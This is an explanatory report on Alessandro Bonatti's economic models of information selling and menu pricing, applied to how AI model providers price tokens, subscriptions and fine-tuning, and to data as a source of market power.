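# Alessandro Bonatti's economic models and competition among AI model providers

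## Bonatti's work and the market it is applied to

Alessandro Bonatti is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who builds mathematical models of how firms set prices and how they buy, sell and use information. He holds the John Norris Maguire professorship in applied economics at MIT Sloan, the university's business school. According to his faculty page, MIT Sloan's *Alessandro Bonatti*, his work lies between game theory and industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete. He co-edits the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, and the consulting firm Keystone lists him among its experts. In February 2025, he and two coauthors released a theory of how companies should price access to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

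That theory grew out of earlier work on selling information. EconPapers' *Details about Alessandro Bonatti* lists a 2012 paper called "Markets for Data". In "The Design and Price of Information" (2018), Bonatti, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics studied a seller who can charge buyers only for what the data add to what they already know. "Selling Information in Competitive Environments" (2024), which Bonatti wrote with Munther Dahleh, Thibaut Horel and Amir Nouripour, studies buyers who compete with each other.

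Other papers concern personal data and the platforms that collect them. "The Economics of Social Data" (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) models an intermediary that buys data from consumers and resells them to firms. Because one person's data also reveal something about other people (a data externality), the intermediary can acquire data more cheaply. "Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms" (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) models platforms that use what they know about their users to sell targeted advertising.

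Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) applied the approach to AI in *The Economics of Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as an information technology, so selling access to it resembles selling information, except that one customer uses the model for many unrelated tasks and pays by the amount of text processed. Their first version has only one seller. They presented the work in October 2025 at the National Bureau of Economic Research's *NBER Market Design Working Group Meeting, Fall 2025* (2025). A version revised in March 2026, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), also covers competition between a leading company and the sellers of freely available models.

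AI is still a small part of Bonatti's work. The three papers he features on his webpage are about privacy, information design and bidding for advertisements. Searches in English and Italian turned up no statement by him on AI safety or on concentration among AI firms. The closest thing is a line in the slides for the pricing talk, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *The Economics of Large Language Models*, which lists "Regulation and antitrust" among future directions, beside investment incentives and bundling. The popular account of the theory, the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* (2026), is a question-and-answer piece with Smolin, and its remarks on the Chinese developer DeepSeek and on falling prices are his.

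Bonatti's writing on digital platforms is closer to policy. In *The Platform Dimension of Digital Privacy* (2023), he argued that regulation at the level of the individual is unlikely to make data collection efficient, and he called competition between data platforms "conspicuously understudied". He discusses Google, Facebook and Alibaba, among others, as businesses that gather data and sell advertising, though all three now build language models or belong to groups that do. Only the pricing papers are about AI providers, so applying this argument or his other models of data to those providers is an inference, not his own claim.

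### Who sells what

The pricing papers describe a market with more kinds of seller than the theory has. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) divides this market into three layers. Creators, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, design and train models. Inference providers run the finished models on large computer clusters to answer customers' requests. Aggregators operate between customers and providers, giving each customer access to hundreds of models through one connection.

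Many companies work in more than one layer. Google trains its own models and runs them in its own cloud. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and also through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Specialists such as Together AI, Cerebras and Groq mostly run models that other firms have made freely available, and compete on speed and reliability. The leading aggregator, OpenRouter, can send a request to whichever provider is cheapest or fastest at that moment, and switch to a fallback model under conditions the customer sets. In late 2025 it charged a 5.5% fee on credit purchases. Customers who used their own account with a provider paid OpenRouter 5% of what the request would have cost there.

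The pricing model treats the creator and inference provider as one seller that knows its cost per unit of use. This describes OpenAI's sale of ChatGPT subscriptions fairly well. It fits less well when a developer reaches Claude through OpenRouter and Amazon's servers, because several firms then influence the final price. However, Smolin extends the theory to resellers, and TSE gives the examples of Quora's Poe and GitHub Copilot, which both sell a monthly allowance that subscribers can use on models from several creators.

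Providers sell the use of their language models by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a fragment of a word. They quote prices per million tokens and charge different rates for input tokens, which make up the customer's request, or prompt, and output tokens, which make up the answer. For example, if a provider charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 500 tokens would cost 0.6 cents plus 0.75 cents, or 1.35 cents in all.

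Output costs more than input because a model processes a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer step by step. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, the intermediate working before the answer. Demirer and colleagues rank these as the most expensive tokens and cached tokens as the cheapest. Cached tokens are text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as standing instructions, which the provider can store instead of processing again.

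A customer can also pay for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on the customer's own examples to make it better at that customer's tasks. An insurer might fine-tune a model on past claims letters. Fine-tuning improves the model for every task the customer has, while input and output tokens serve only a single task, so fine-tuning benefits heavy users more than light ones. Bergemann and colleagues include this difference in their economic model by treating fine-tuning tokens as a separate purchase.

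A seller's freedom to set prices depends largely on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The creator of a closed model keeps the trained parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) to itself and decides who may sell access and on what terms. Anyone may download, run and fine-tune the trained parameters of an open-weight model (often called "open-source"), and any inference provider can offer it. Meta's Llama models are the best-known early example, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released others. With many hosts selling an identical product, prices fall towards the cost of running it, while Demirer and colleagues find that prices of closed models tend to stay higher and more stable. In the pricing model, sellers of open-weight models are therefore a competitive fringe, meaning rivals who compete so hard that they sell at cost.

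### Screening and the price of not knowing the customer

A company with some power over its price still cannot see what its product is worth to each customer. A student and a law firm may send requests of the same length but value the answers very differently. The standard response is screening, in which the seller offers a menu of plans so that customers reveal by their choice how much they value the product. The pricing papers build on Mussa and Rosen's 1978 analysis of such menus.

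A seller has two customers. The light user would pay 20 for a small plan and has no use for a larger one. The heavy user would pay 35 for the small plan and 60 for a large one. If the seller could tell them apart, it would charge them 20 and 60 and collect 80. If it can't, it must post both prices and let each customer choose. With the small plan priced at 20, the heavy user could buy it and gain 15. The large plan must leave the heavy user at least as well off, so it can cost at most 45, and the seller collects 65.

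The missing 15 is the information rent, the surplus that a seller must leave to high-value customers to stop them from choosing a cheaper plan. The rent grows with how attractive the small plan is to those customers, which gives the seller a reason to make that plan worse. Suppose the seller adds a daily limit that the light user hardly notices and the heavy user hates, so that the small plan is now worth 18 to the light user and 25 to the heavy user. Its price must drop to 18, but the heavy user would now gain only 7 by taking it, so the price of the large plan can rise to 53. Revenue goes up from 65 to 71. In this example, the limit doesn't reduce the seller's costs, and it makes the small plan worth 2 less to the light user. It raises revenue because it makes the small plan a worse alternative for the heavy user.

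Whether the small plan is worth offering depends on how many light and heavy users there are. The original plan, without the daily limit, brings in 20 from each light user but costs the seller 15 on each heavy user, because heavy users would pay the full 60 if they had no smaller plan to choose.

| Customers | Revenue with the small plan | Revenue without it | Gain per light user |
|---|---|---|---|
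| 5 light, 1 heavy | 145 | 60 | 17 |
| 1 light, 1 heavy | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 1 light, 2 heavy | 110 | 120 | −10 |

The last column is the light user's virtual value: a customer's value minus the information rent that serving them forces the seller to leave to higher-value customers. Write v for what a customer would pay for the small plan and n for the number of customers, with L for light and H for heavy. The light user's virtual value is then

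v_L − (n_H / n_L) × (v_H − v_L),

which with equal numbers is 20 − 15 = 5. Bergemann and colleagues derive the same expression for a market with two types of customer. The heavy user has nobody above, so for that customer value and virtual value coincide.

A profit-maximizing seller compares cost with virtual value rather than value. If a light user would pay 20 for a small plan that costs 8 to provide, selling it would create a social gain of 12. But if there is one heavy user for each light user, the plan's virtual value is only 5, which is less than its cost, so the seller drops it. Much of what the theory predicts about cheap tiers comes from this gap between value and virtual value.

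With a range of customers instead of two, the formula for virtual value becomes v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v), where F(v) is the share of customers whose value is v or less and f(v) is the density of customers around v. The subtracted term includes 1 − F(v), the share of customers above v, because improving the offer to customers at v raises the rent of everyone above them. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, virtual value is 2v − 1. This is negative for customers with values below one half, so a monopolist would turn them away even if serving them cost almost nothing.

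### What a model can establish

The theorems in Bonatti's papers follow from their premises, just as the arithmetic in this example does. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin assume that customers know what the product is worth to them, that the seller knows only how those values are distributed, and that each further token spent on a task helps less than the one before. From these and some more technical assumptions, they prove which menu earns the seller the most. The proof does not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic is in that seller's position. If a rival offered the heavy user an equally good large plan for 30, the seller could not keep charging 45, even though the reasoning from the premises would still be valid.

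Bergemann and colleagues write that each element of their theory has a direct counterpart in what providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub charge. This resemblance is encouraging but not conclusive, because a company short of computing capacity might also put a tight limit on its cheapest plan without considering information rents. Distinguishing the two explanations would require figures that companies keep private, especially what it costs them to serve a token and what their customers would have been willing to pay.

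The evidence on competition among AI providers therefore consists of two bodies of theory, one about pricing access to models and one about data, and observations of the market, which can test some of the theories' premises. Demirer and colleagues use records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Such records can show how many sellers a customer can choose from and whether customers use several providers' models at the same time (multi-homing). Demirer, like Bonatti, works at MIT Sloan and has written with him on data and privacy, and the study's acknowledgements thank Bonatti.

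It also covers only businesses that connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), not consumer subscriptions. Figures that Bergemann and colleagues collected for their talk show that consumers brought in about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in October 2024, while Anthropic earned 70% to 75% of its revenue from API and enterprise customers in May 2025. By those figures, API records cover the core of Anthropic's business but a much smaller part of OpenAI's.

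## How providers set prices: the theory of token budgets and tiers

A provider of language models knows less about its customers than the seller in the two-plan example did. One customer may use a model for hundreds of tasks and value each differently. The provider can't see the tasks, their values, or how the customer divides the tokens among them after buying them. The February 2025 version of Bergemann and colleagues' economic model reduces all this to one number per customer, so ordinary screening applies.

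### From many tasks to one number

For each task, the customer chooses a quantity x of input tokens, which give the model context, and y of output tokens, which allow a fuller answer or more reasoning. The customer also chooses a quantity z of fine-tuning tokens, which improve every task at once. In the leading case, the quality of the result on one task is

x^α y^β (b + z)^γ,

where b is the quality of the model before fine-tuning and the exponents α, β and γ are positive and add up to less than 1. Each further token therefore helps less than the one before. The 2025 version holds b fixed and assumes that every customer has data to fine-tune on. The customer's benefit from task i is its quality times wᵢ, the value that the customer puts on it.

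A customer with a token budget, a quantity of tokens to spread over tasks as they like, will spend more of it on the more valuable tasks. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if the customer divides the budget in the best way, the total benefit is θ × Q. Here Q is the quality formula applied to the customer's total tokens, and θ, the aggregate type, is

θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−α−β)) di)^(1−α−β).

If α and β are both 1/4, θ is the square root of the average squared task value. A copy editor who values every task at 0.5 has a θ of 0.5. So does a lawyer who values a quarter of tasks at 1 and the rest at 0. The lawyer's tasks are worth half as much on average, but the lawyer can spend all the tokens on the valuable quarter. Any token budget is therefore worth the same to both customers, so they choose the same plan.

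The result requires every task to use tokens in the same way. If some tasks depend mostly on long inputs and others on long outputs, one number may not be enough, and the 2025 version leaves that case to later work. In slides from October 2025, Bergemann and colleagues allow more classes of token and easier or harder substitution between them, but keep the same diminishing returns for every task.

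### The best menu for a single seller

With only θ hidden, the seller faces the problem that Mussa and Rosen solved in 1978. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost of providing quality Q, and C′(Q) the cost of one more unit of it. The efficient quality for a customer is the one at which C′(Q) = θ. The seller earns the most by choosing instead

C′(Q) = φ(θ),

where φ(θ) is the customer's virtual value, calculated as before but with θ in place of v. Since φ(θ) is less than θ for everyone but the highest type, all other customers get less quality than would be efficient. The seller shrinks their budgets but keeps the cheapest mix of input, output and fine-tuning tokens for the quality it provides. A distorted mix would raise its costs without helping it to tell customers apart.

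The 2025 version turns this solution into a menu of two-part tariffs, each with a fixed fee and a price per token. Each token's price is its cost multiplied by a markup of θ/φ(θ), which is the same for every kind of token.

In the paper's worked example, all three exponents are 1/4, b is 1 and every token costs 1/8 to process. Customers differ in how many of their tasks matter to them and in how much those tasks are worth, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The virtual value is then (3θ − 1)/2, which is negative for θ below 1/3. The seller turns away these customers, who make up five ninths of the total, although each would pay more than the processing cost for at least a few tokens. The table compares two of the customers the seller does serve, with tokens in arbitrary units.

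| | θ = 1/2 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, output and fine-tuning tokens | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 16, 16, 15 |
| Markup | 2 | 1 |
| Price per token | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Fixed fee | 0.083 | 0.708 |
| Total payment | 0.208 | 6.583 |
| Cost to the seller | 0.063 | 5.875 |
| Average payment per token | 0.417 | 0.140 |

For the customer with θ = 1/2, the efficient quantities would be one input token and one output token, four times what the menu provides. The customer with θ = 1 gets the efficient quantities and pays the seller's cost for each token, so the seller's profit on that customer comes entirely from the fixed fee.

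Customers start to fine-tune at θ = 2/3, although fine-tuning would be efficient from θ = 1/2. As a result, one customer in nine fine-tunes instead of one in four. By the paper's formulas, the customers who fine-tune bring in slightly more than half of the profit.

The seller's profit is 0.090 per potential customer. It would be 0.101 if the seller could also control use by task, for example by capping the number of tasks in each plan, because the seller would then need to screen customers only by the value of a task. According to the slides, such control adds nothing if knowing θ reveals nothing about the relative values of a customer's tasks. The example doesn't meet this condition, since only a customer with many valuable tasks can have a θ near 1.

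The 2025 abstract describes these tariffs as having "higher markups for more intensive users". But under a standard assumption about the distribution of customers, the paper's formulas give a markup that falls as θ rises. In the example, the markup falls from 2 to 1, while the total that a customer pays above cost rises from 0.146 to 0.708. The slides describe quantity discounts, which is consistent with the formulas.

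A prepaid budget can also produce the same outcome. In the slides, the customer buys a budget and spends it on tokens priced at marginal cost. The customer with θ = 1/2 would pay 0.208 for credit worth 0.063, and the customer with θ = 1 would pay 6.583 for credit worth 5.875. In the abstract of their March 2026 revision, Bergemann and colleagues call such plans "committed-spend contracts" and present them as the main result. In his March 2026 interview with TSE, Smolin also describes minimum-spend plans, in which customers promise to spend a certain amount each month in return for lower prices per token.

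### A leader and a fringe that sells at cost

All of this assumes a single seller. The slides add a competitive fringe, which sells open-weight models at cost, and call the proprietary seller the leader. A customer may use both kinds of model, but only one for each task. The fringe has a lower basic cost, while the leader's model responds better to fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning improves all tasks at once, the leader's advantage grows with the quality a customer wants. The slides' theorem covers the case where fine-tuning does not improve the fringe's models.

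Here σ is the returns to tokens spent on a task (α + β in the earlier formula), γ_L is the leader's returns to fine-tuning, and c_L and c_F are the cost levels of the leader and the fringe. Customers divide into three regions by θ, any of which may be empty.

Customers with a low θ buy only from the fringe, because the fringe can provide the small amount of quality they want at a lower cost than the leader can.

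Customers in the middle buy only from the leader, which sells them the limit quality, just enough that they don't top up with tokens from the fringe:

q̂(θ) = (θσ / c_F)^(σ / ((1 − σ)(σ + γ_L))).

The slides' equations imply that this gives these customers the same quality they would have bought from the fringe alone, at the price the fringe would have charged. They therefore gain nothing from the leader's better technology, and the leader keeps the whole cost saving.

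Customers with a high θ also buy only from the leader, and their virtual value sets the quantity:

q(θ) = ((σ + γ_L) φ(θ) / c_L)^(1 / (1 − σ − γ_L)).

The fringe's cost doesn't appear in this formula, so a cheaper fringe leaves the quantity unchanged, but it does change what these customers pay. Suppose σ is 1/2, γ_L is 1/4, c_L is 0.25 and θ is evenly spread between 0 and 1. The table shows the effect of a fall in c_F from 0.20 to 0.16.

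| Customer's θ | Seller | Quality | Payment | Customer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Fringe | 1.00 → 1.25 | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.20 → 0.25 |
| 0.60 | Leader → fringe | 1.50 → 1.88 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.45 → 0.56 |
| 0.65 | Leader | 1.63 → 2.03 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.53 → 0.66 |
| 0.90 | Leader | 13.8 → 13.8 | 10.53 → 10.38 | 1.91 → 2.07 |

(Payment and surplus are equal in the first three rows only because σ is 1/2.)

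The leader loses its least valuable customers, and the lowest θ it serves rises from 0.56 to 0.63. The customer at θ = 0.65 stays, moves to a larger plan and spends more, although the old plan would now cost 0.42 instead of 0.53. Without any fringe, the leader would have sold this customer a quality of only 0.73. The customer at θ = 0.90 keeps the same plan and gets a discount of about 1.5%, because the leader's plans for mid-range customers have become more attractive. This pattern matches Smolin's advice that proprietary firms facing open-weight rivals lower prices for mid-range users.

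In July 2026, Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Claude Fable 5, then its best model, from its subscriptions and sell it only at API prices. It kept the model in its Max plans instead. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi 3 had perhaps contributed. If he is right, most of the pressure came from another proprietary company. The slides leave competition between differentiated models to future work, so the theory doesn't yet cover this case.

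### How the theory compares with price lists

Subscriptions come in tiers, as the theory predicts, but the quantity discounts are less clear. Anthropic charges $20 a month for its Pro plan, and its *What is the Max plan?* lists a price of $100 for five times as much use. Anthropic's November 2026 plan comparison lists the Ultra plan at ten times Pro's weekly limit, and the software vendor AI Toolbox gives its price as $200. The price thus rises in proportion to the weekly allowance. In March 2026, Anthropic's $200 plan was still called Max 20x, and a subscriber paid ten times the price of Pro for nominally twenty times the use.

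Heavier users now get other benefits. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, while Pro subscribers must pay extra for it. The two larger plans also include monthly API credit equal to their price, $100 and $200 respectively, so the subscription is effectively free for anyone who would have bought that credit anyway.

OpenAI also screens customers by speed, which is not a separate feature of the economic model. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and only the $500 plan includes the "Ultrafast" versions of its AI models.

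Anthropic's prepaid credit matches the theory more closely. As of July 2026, its *Buy usage bundles* offered $50 of credit for $45, $250 for $200 and $1,000 for $700, which subscribers could spend across several products. The bundles form a menu of budgets with a published quantity discount, though individuals could buy only $2,000 of discounted credit a month. For its largest customers, Anthropic advertises "tiered incentives on committed spend", which sounds like Smolin's minimum-spend plan, but it doesn't publish the terms.

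Subscriptions can also work as two-part tariffs, which combine a fixed fee with a charge for extra use. Anthropic says subscribers who reach their limit can continue at standard API rates, and OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* describes a similar arrangement. In the theory, a higher fixed fee buys a lower price per token, but Anthropic charges Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers the same rates for extra use, apart from the discount on bundles.

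Fine-tuning prices fit the theory worst. In the model, the customers who fine-tune have the highest θ, so they should pay the lowest markup on their tokens. The 2025 version reports that OpenAI charged more per token for a fine-tuned model than for the standard one, but assumes that both cost the same to run. The extra charge might reflect the cost of hosting a separate model for each customer, which the theory leaves out.

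OpenAI is now withdrawing fine-tuning. Its November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, still includes a price of $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, but describes fine-tuning as closed to new users. OpenAI says that from January 6, 2027, existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-serve platform either. Anyone can still fine-tune an open-weight model. This fits poorly with the competition model, in which fine-tuning gives the leader its advantage and does nothing for the fringe's models. The mathematics would still work with another input that improves all of a customer's tasks at once. A proprietary company might have one, such as a connection to the customer's files, but the slides don't include that argument.

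### Linear prices and the risk of explaining everything

Developers who use an API mostly face linear prices, meaning they pay the same price per token however much they buy. In Anthropic's *Pricing*, for example, a 900,000-token request costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one. OpenAI's prices are also linear, with half-price and faster services as separate options. These lists don't look like the profit-maximizing menu. Smolin argues that linear prices correspond to maximizing the total value created, so providers are putting adoption and growth before short-term profit. As evidence, he cites the price of GPT-4-class capability, which fell by around 90% in 16 months.

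The theory explains tiered prices by profit and linear prices by growth, so one objection is that it can fit almost any price list. The objection is stronger because API prices have been explained in two ways. In February 2025, Bergemann and colleagues counted OpenAI's API prices among the nonlinear menus that resembled their profit-maximizing solution, partly because token prices depended on fine-tuning. A year later, Smolin attributed API prices to an aim other than maximizing profit.

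Smolin's reading also requires more than a constant price per token, because total value is greatest when that price equals marginal cost, and a constant price can be far above cost. Falling prices don't show that prices are getting closer to cost, because costs may have fallen just as fast. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces that a million input tokens cost $8, down from $10 for the previous version, and a million output tokens cost $40, down from $50. Cheaper computing, stronger rivals or a wish to grow could each explain those cuts.

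Linear prices may also be a way to prevent resale. If large developers paid much less per token, some could resell access to small ones, and the seller could no longer charge small developers more. The published prices also leave out the volume discounts that Anthropic negotiates case by case. If the largest customers get substantial discounts, API pricing is nonlinear and fits profit maximization better than it fits Smolin's reading.

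The theory predicts that a profit-maximizing seller will not charge heavy users a higher markup than light users, and that each of its plans will apply the same markup to input and output tokens. Testing either prediction requires data on costs, and public price lists offer only a hint. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on all its current models, and OpenAI does the same on its four flagship models, whose prices differ by a factor of 100. If the markups were uniform, output would have to cost the provider five times as much as input on every one of these models. It seems more likely that the providers set the ratio by a rule of thumb.

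### Who counts the tokens

The economic model assumes that the provider reports the number of tokens honestly. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, show why a provider might not. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A language model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees only the word and can't tell which tokens the model generated, but pays twice as much.

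One remedy would be to make providers disclose each token's probability, which would expose implausible splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is then computationally hard. But they also built a fast method that finds longer plausible splits often enough to be profitable, and tested it on open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. They show that providers have an incentive and a way to report longer splits, but don't accuse any provider of doing so.

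They propose charging by the character instead. They prove that, if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only prices proportional to the number of characters remove the incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens. A provider could switch and keep the same average profit margin. Charging by the character wouldn't protect customers from being overcharged for hidden reasoning, because they can't count its characters either.

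In the pricing theory, overstated token counts would be a hidden price increase, because each budget would buy less than the customer expected when choosing it. Subscribers already choose with little information. Anthropic describes its allowances as multiples of the Pro plan instead of numbers of tokens, and reserves the right to impose further limits. When OpenAI doubled some of its allowances, it warned that subscribers might not complete twice as many tasks. The theory assumes customers know exactly what each plan is worth to them, which is hard to know when the plan's size is unstated.

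## Data as a source of market power: the theory

In the pricing model, a provider learns nothing from its customers' data. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the language model's basic quality doesn't depend on how many users it has, and that customers already have their fine-tuning data. The pricing model therefore doesn't cover the common argument that the AI companies with the most users will collect the most data and extend their lead over rivals.

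Three of Bonatti's other papers treat data as a source of profit, though applying them to AI providers is this report's inference.

### Why one person's data are cheap

In "The Economics of Social Data", Bergemann and colleagues study a market with many consumers, one firm and one intermediary. Each consumer has only a rough idea of how much the firm's product is worth to her. The intermediary pays consumers for this information, sells it to the firm, and shares the pooled results with the consumers. This helps consumers decide how much to buy, but it also helps the firm decide how much to charge.

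The intermediary only has to compensate a consumer for the harm that her own data do her. If she refuses to sell, the firm still learns about her from everyone else. Let G be the share of the variation in consumers' values that the pooled data explain, and G₋ the share they would explain without her. Her payment is then

3/8 × (G − G₋),

while the firm pays G/4 for each consumer. The intermediary makes a profit if G₋ is at least a third of G.

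An example that is not in the paper shows how quickly the payment shrinks. Suppose all users share one trait, which has a variance of 1, and each user gives a signal of it with a noise variance of 1. If both are normally distributed, the uncertainty left after N signals is 1/(1 + N). The first signal cuts it by 0.5 and the hundredth by about 0.0001. The hundredth user's data are nearly worthless alone, yet the hundred signals together remove 99% of the uncertainty. If the trait is how much people value the firm's product, the paper's formulas give these amounts:

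| Consumers | Loss to each before payment | Payment to each | Total paid to consumers | Total paid by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.136 | 0.0034 | 0.034 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 0.126 | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 24.75 |

With a single consumer, the intermediary must cover her whole loss and can't make a profit. With a hundred consumers, each loses 0.126 but accepts a payment of 0.00004, because refusing would hardly protect her. The intermediary therefore pays less in total for the data of a hundred people than for the data of one. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of consumers grows, the payment to each falls to zero, the total stays below a fixed limit, and the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to the size of the market.

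That result depends on anonymity. If the firm knows who gave which signal, it can charge personal prices, and the intermediary must pay each consumer for revealing the traits she doesn't share with others. Those payments never shrink to zero, so anonymous data cost less and a profit-seeking intermediary prefers to remove names.

In this model, some useful exchanges of data don't happen. Suppose patients' needs for a treatment vary independently, but all the patients misjudge its risks in the same way. Pooling their data could correct the shared mistake. But the firm can't learn one patient's needs from the others' data, so each patient can demand full compensation for revealing her own, and no intermediary can profit from the exchange.

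AI providers resemble the intermediary in that people give them their chats in return for a service, and one user's corrections can show what other users want. Bergemann and colleagues note that platforms usually pay with free services instead of money, and that this doesn't change the nature of the data externality. The harm in their model comes from a firm that uses the data to raise prices, so a provider that uses chats only to improve its answers doesn't cause it. The model fits better if the provider uses chats to work out what its customers would pay, or sells advertisers access to them. Chats can also contain details that other people's data wouldn't reveal, such as an illness or a business plan, so their owners have more reason to hold out for compensation.

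Cheap data also needn't give the largest provider much of a lead. In the signal example, a provider with 1,000 users reduces the uncertainty to 0.001 and a rival with 100 users reduces it to 0.01, so the rival learns almost as much. Size matters more for rare tasks. If one user in 10,000 asks about a certain kind of contract, a provider with a million users gets a hundred signals about it, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.01. A provider with 10,000 users gets one signal, which reduces it only to 0.5.

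### A platform that knows more than its users

In *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*, Bergemann and Bonatti (2023) model a platform that knows which seller's products suit each consumer best, while consumers and sellers know less. Each seller pays the platform a fixed advertising budget, and the platform shows each consumer one sponsored product. Sellers also have their own websites, where other consumers shop and where the platform's users can go after seeing an advertisement.

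These websites limit what sellers can charge on the platform. The paper's simplest case has one seller and two equally common types of consumer. As an illustration, suppose low-value consumers would pay 2 per unit of quality and high-value consumers 3, and a product of quality q costs q²/2 to make. On the platform, the seller knows each consumer's type and offers the efficient quality, 2 or 3. On its website, it must screen consumers with a menu, as in the two-plan example, so it lowers the quality of the cheaper product to protect the price of the better one.

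A high-value consumer on the platform could also buy from the menu on the seller's website, so the platform offer must leave her at least as well off. This gives the seller a second reason to worsen the cheap product on that menu. If a share λ of consumers use the platform, the quality of that product is 2 − 1/(1 − λ), or zero if this is negative.

| Share on the platform | Quality of the cheap product off the platform | Price of the better product | High-value consumer's surplus |
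|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.67 | 8.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Once half of consumers use the platform, the website no longer offers the cheap product and high-value consumers keep no surplus anywhere. Bergemann and Bonatti prove a similar result for a market with many sellers. At given prices, consumers prefer the platform because it matches them with better products, but as more of them join, prices rise on and off the platform and all consumers are worse off.

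Competition among sellers doesn't prevent this. Consumers expect the sponsored product to be their best match, and looking further takes some effort, so they consider only the advertised seller. A seller that refuses to pay therefore loses every consumer on the platform, including those who would have liked its products best. The platform can demand nearly all the profit sellers make there, leaving them only enough to compensate for worsening their own websites. As the number of sellers grows without limit, the platform captures all the surplus it creates.

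The platform's power over sellers depends on knowing more than consumers do about how much they value each seller's products. If consumers knew this exactly, prices would stay the same but the platform couldn't charge sellers as much. If the platform also showed consumers the prices every seller charges elsewhere, sellers would have to compete for its users, and prices would fall.

An AI assistant that recommends products could become such a platform if sellers paid for its recommendations and users rarely checked the alternatives. It might learn a user's tastes from months of conversation, which would give it the necessary information advantage. An assistant that listed many sellers with their prices would be closer to the more competitive version. It could even search every shop with almost no effort from the user, removing the search costs that keep consumers with one seller. Whether it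 did so would depend partly on who paid for the assistant. A coding assistant that earns its money from subscriptions and has no sellers to charge falls outside the model.

Bergemann and Bonatti also assume a single platform. Someone who used two assistants could compare their recommendations, and a seller that one assistant left out could still reach that person through the other.

### Selling the same data to rivals

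A data owner can also sell to companies that compete with each other. In *Selling Information in Competitive Environments*, Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2022) study a seller who knows which of two actions is right. Each buyer gains from choosing the right action and loses when a rival chooses it. The seller doesn't know how much the information is worth to each buyer, so it must both screen buyers and decide what to tell them.

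A simplified example with known values shows why exclusivity can be profitable for the seller. Company A gains 3 from the right choice and company B gains 1. Without the seller's information, each guesses correctly half the time. Each company loses a fraction r of its own gain when its rival is right, so r measures the intensity of competition. The seller can tell either company that its rival will get the information if the company refuses to buy.

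If the seller informs both companies, A will pay 1.5 and B will pay 0.5, for a total of 2. If it informs only A, it can charge 1.5 × (1 + r). With no rivalry (r = 0), that is 1.5, so the seller earns more by selling to both. With r = 0.5, it is 2.25, so the seller earns more by selling only to A, which is now paying partly to keep B uninformed.

The seller would earn even more by misleading B, but B would ignore advice that was wrong more often than B's own guess. Bonatti and colleagues use the term "obedience" for the requirement that buyers be willing to follow the advice they get. Because of it, the seller can leave a buyer no better informed than before, but can't make the buyer worse informed. If A and B could already guess correctly 90% of the time, an exclusive sale to A would bring in only 0.45, and a sale to both 0.4.

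In the paper's examples, stronger competition raises the seller's revenue but lowers the total payoff. When r is above 1, the buyers face a prisoner's dilemma in which each wants the information, but both would do better if neither acted on it.

By analogy, an AI company might pay extra for an exclusive licence to train on a publisher's archive. The premium would depend on how much the archive added to what rival models had already learned from public text, just as the price in the example depends on how well B can guess. The premium would be small if rivals had already copied the archive, could buy a similar one, or could train on the answers of the model trained on it.

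Unlike the information in the economic model, a licence can also protect the AI company from a copyright lawsuit. This protection is worth the same whether or not rivals have it, so a publisher might sell to several AI companies even if they competed fiercely. Testing the theory on a particular deal would require knowing whether the publisher may license the same archive to others, and how much the buyer would have paid without exclusivity.

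### Does more data keep the leader ahead?

None of these three models includes a loop in which more users provide more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Hagiu and Wright (2020) model this loop in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period, and the one with the better offer wins the whole market. Consumers would pay up to the basic value of a firm's product plus f(N), the value of what the firm has learned from serving the market for N periods.

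Winning therefore brings data as well as revenue, and a firm may sell below cost to get them. If both firms have the same learning curve, the entrant wins when its basic product is better by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δʲ [f(N_I + j) − f(N_E + j)],

where the sum runs over all future periods j, N_I and N_E are the periods that the incumbent and the entrant have already served, and δ is the weight on profits one period ahead. Δ is thus a weighted average of the incumbent's lead in learning, now and later, if each firm were to keep learning at the same pace.

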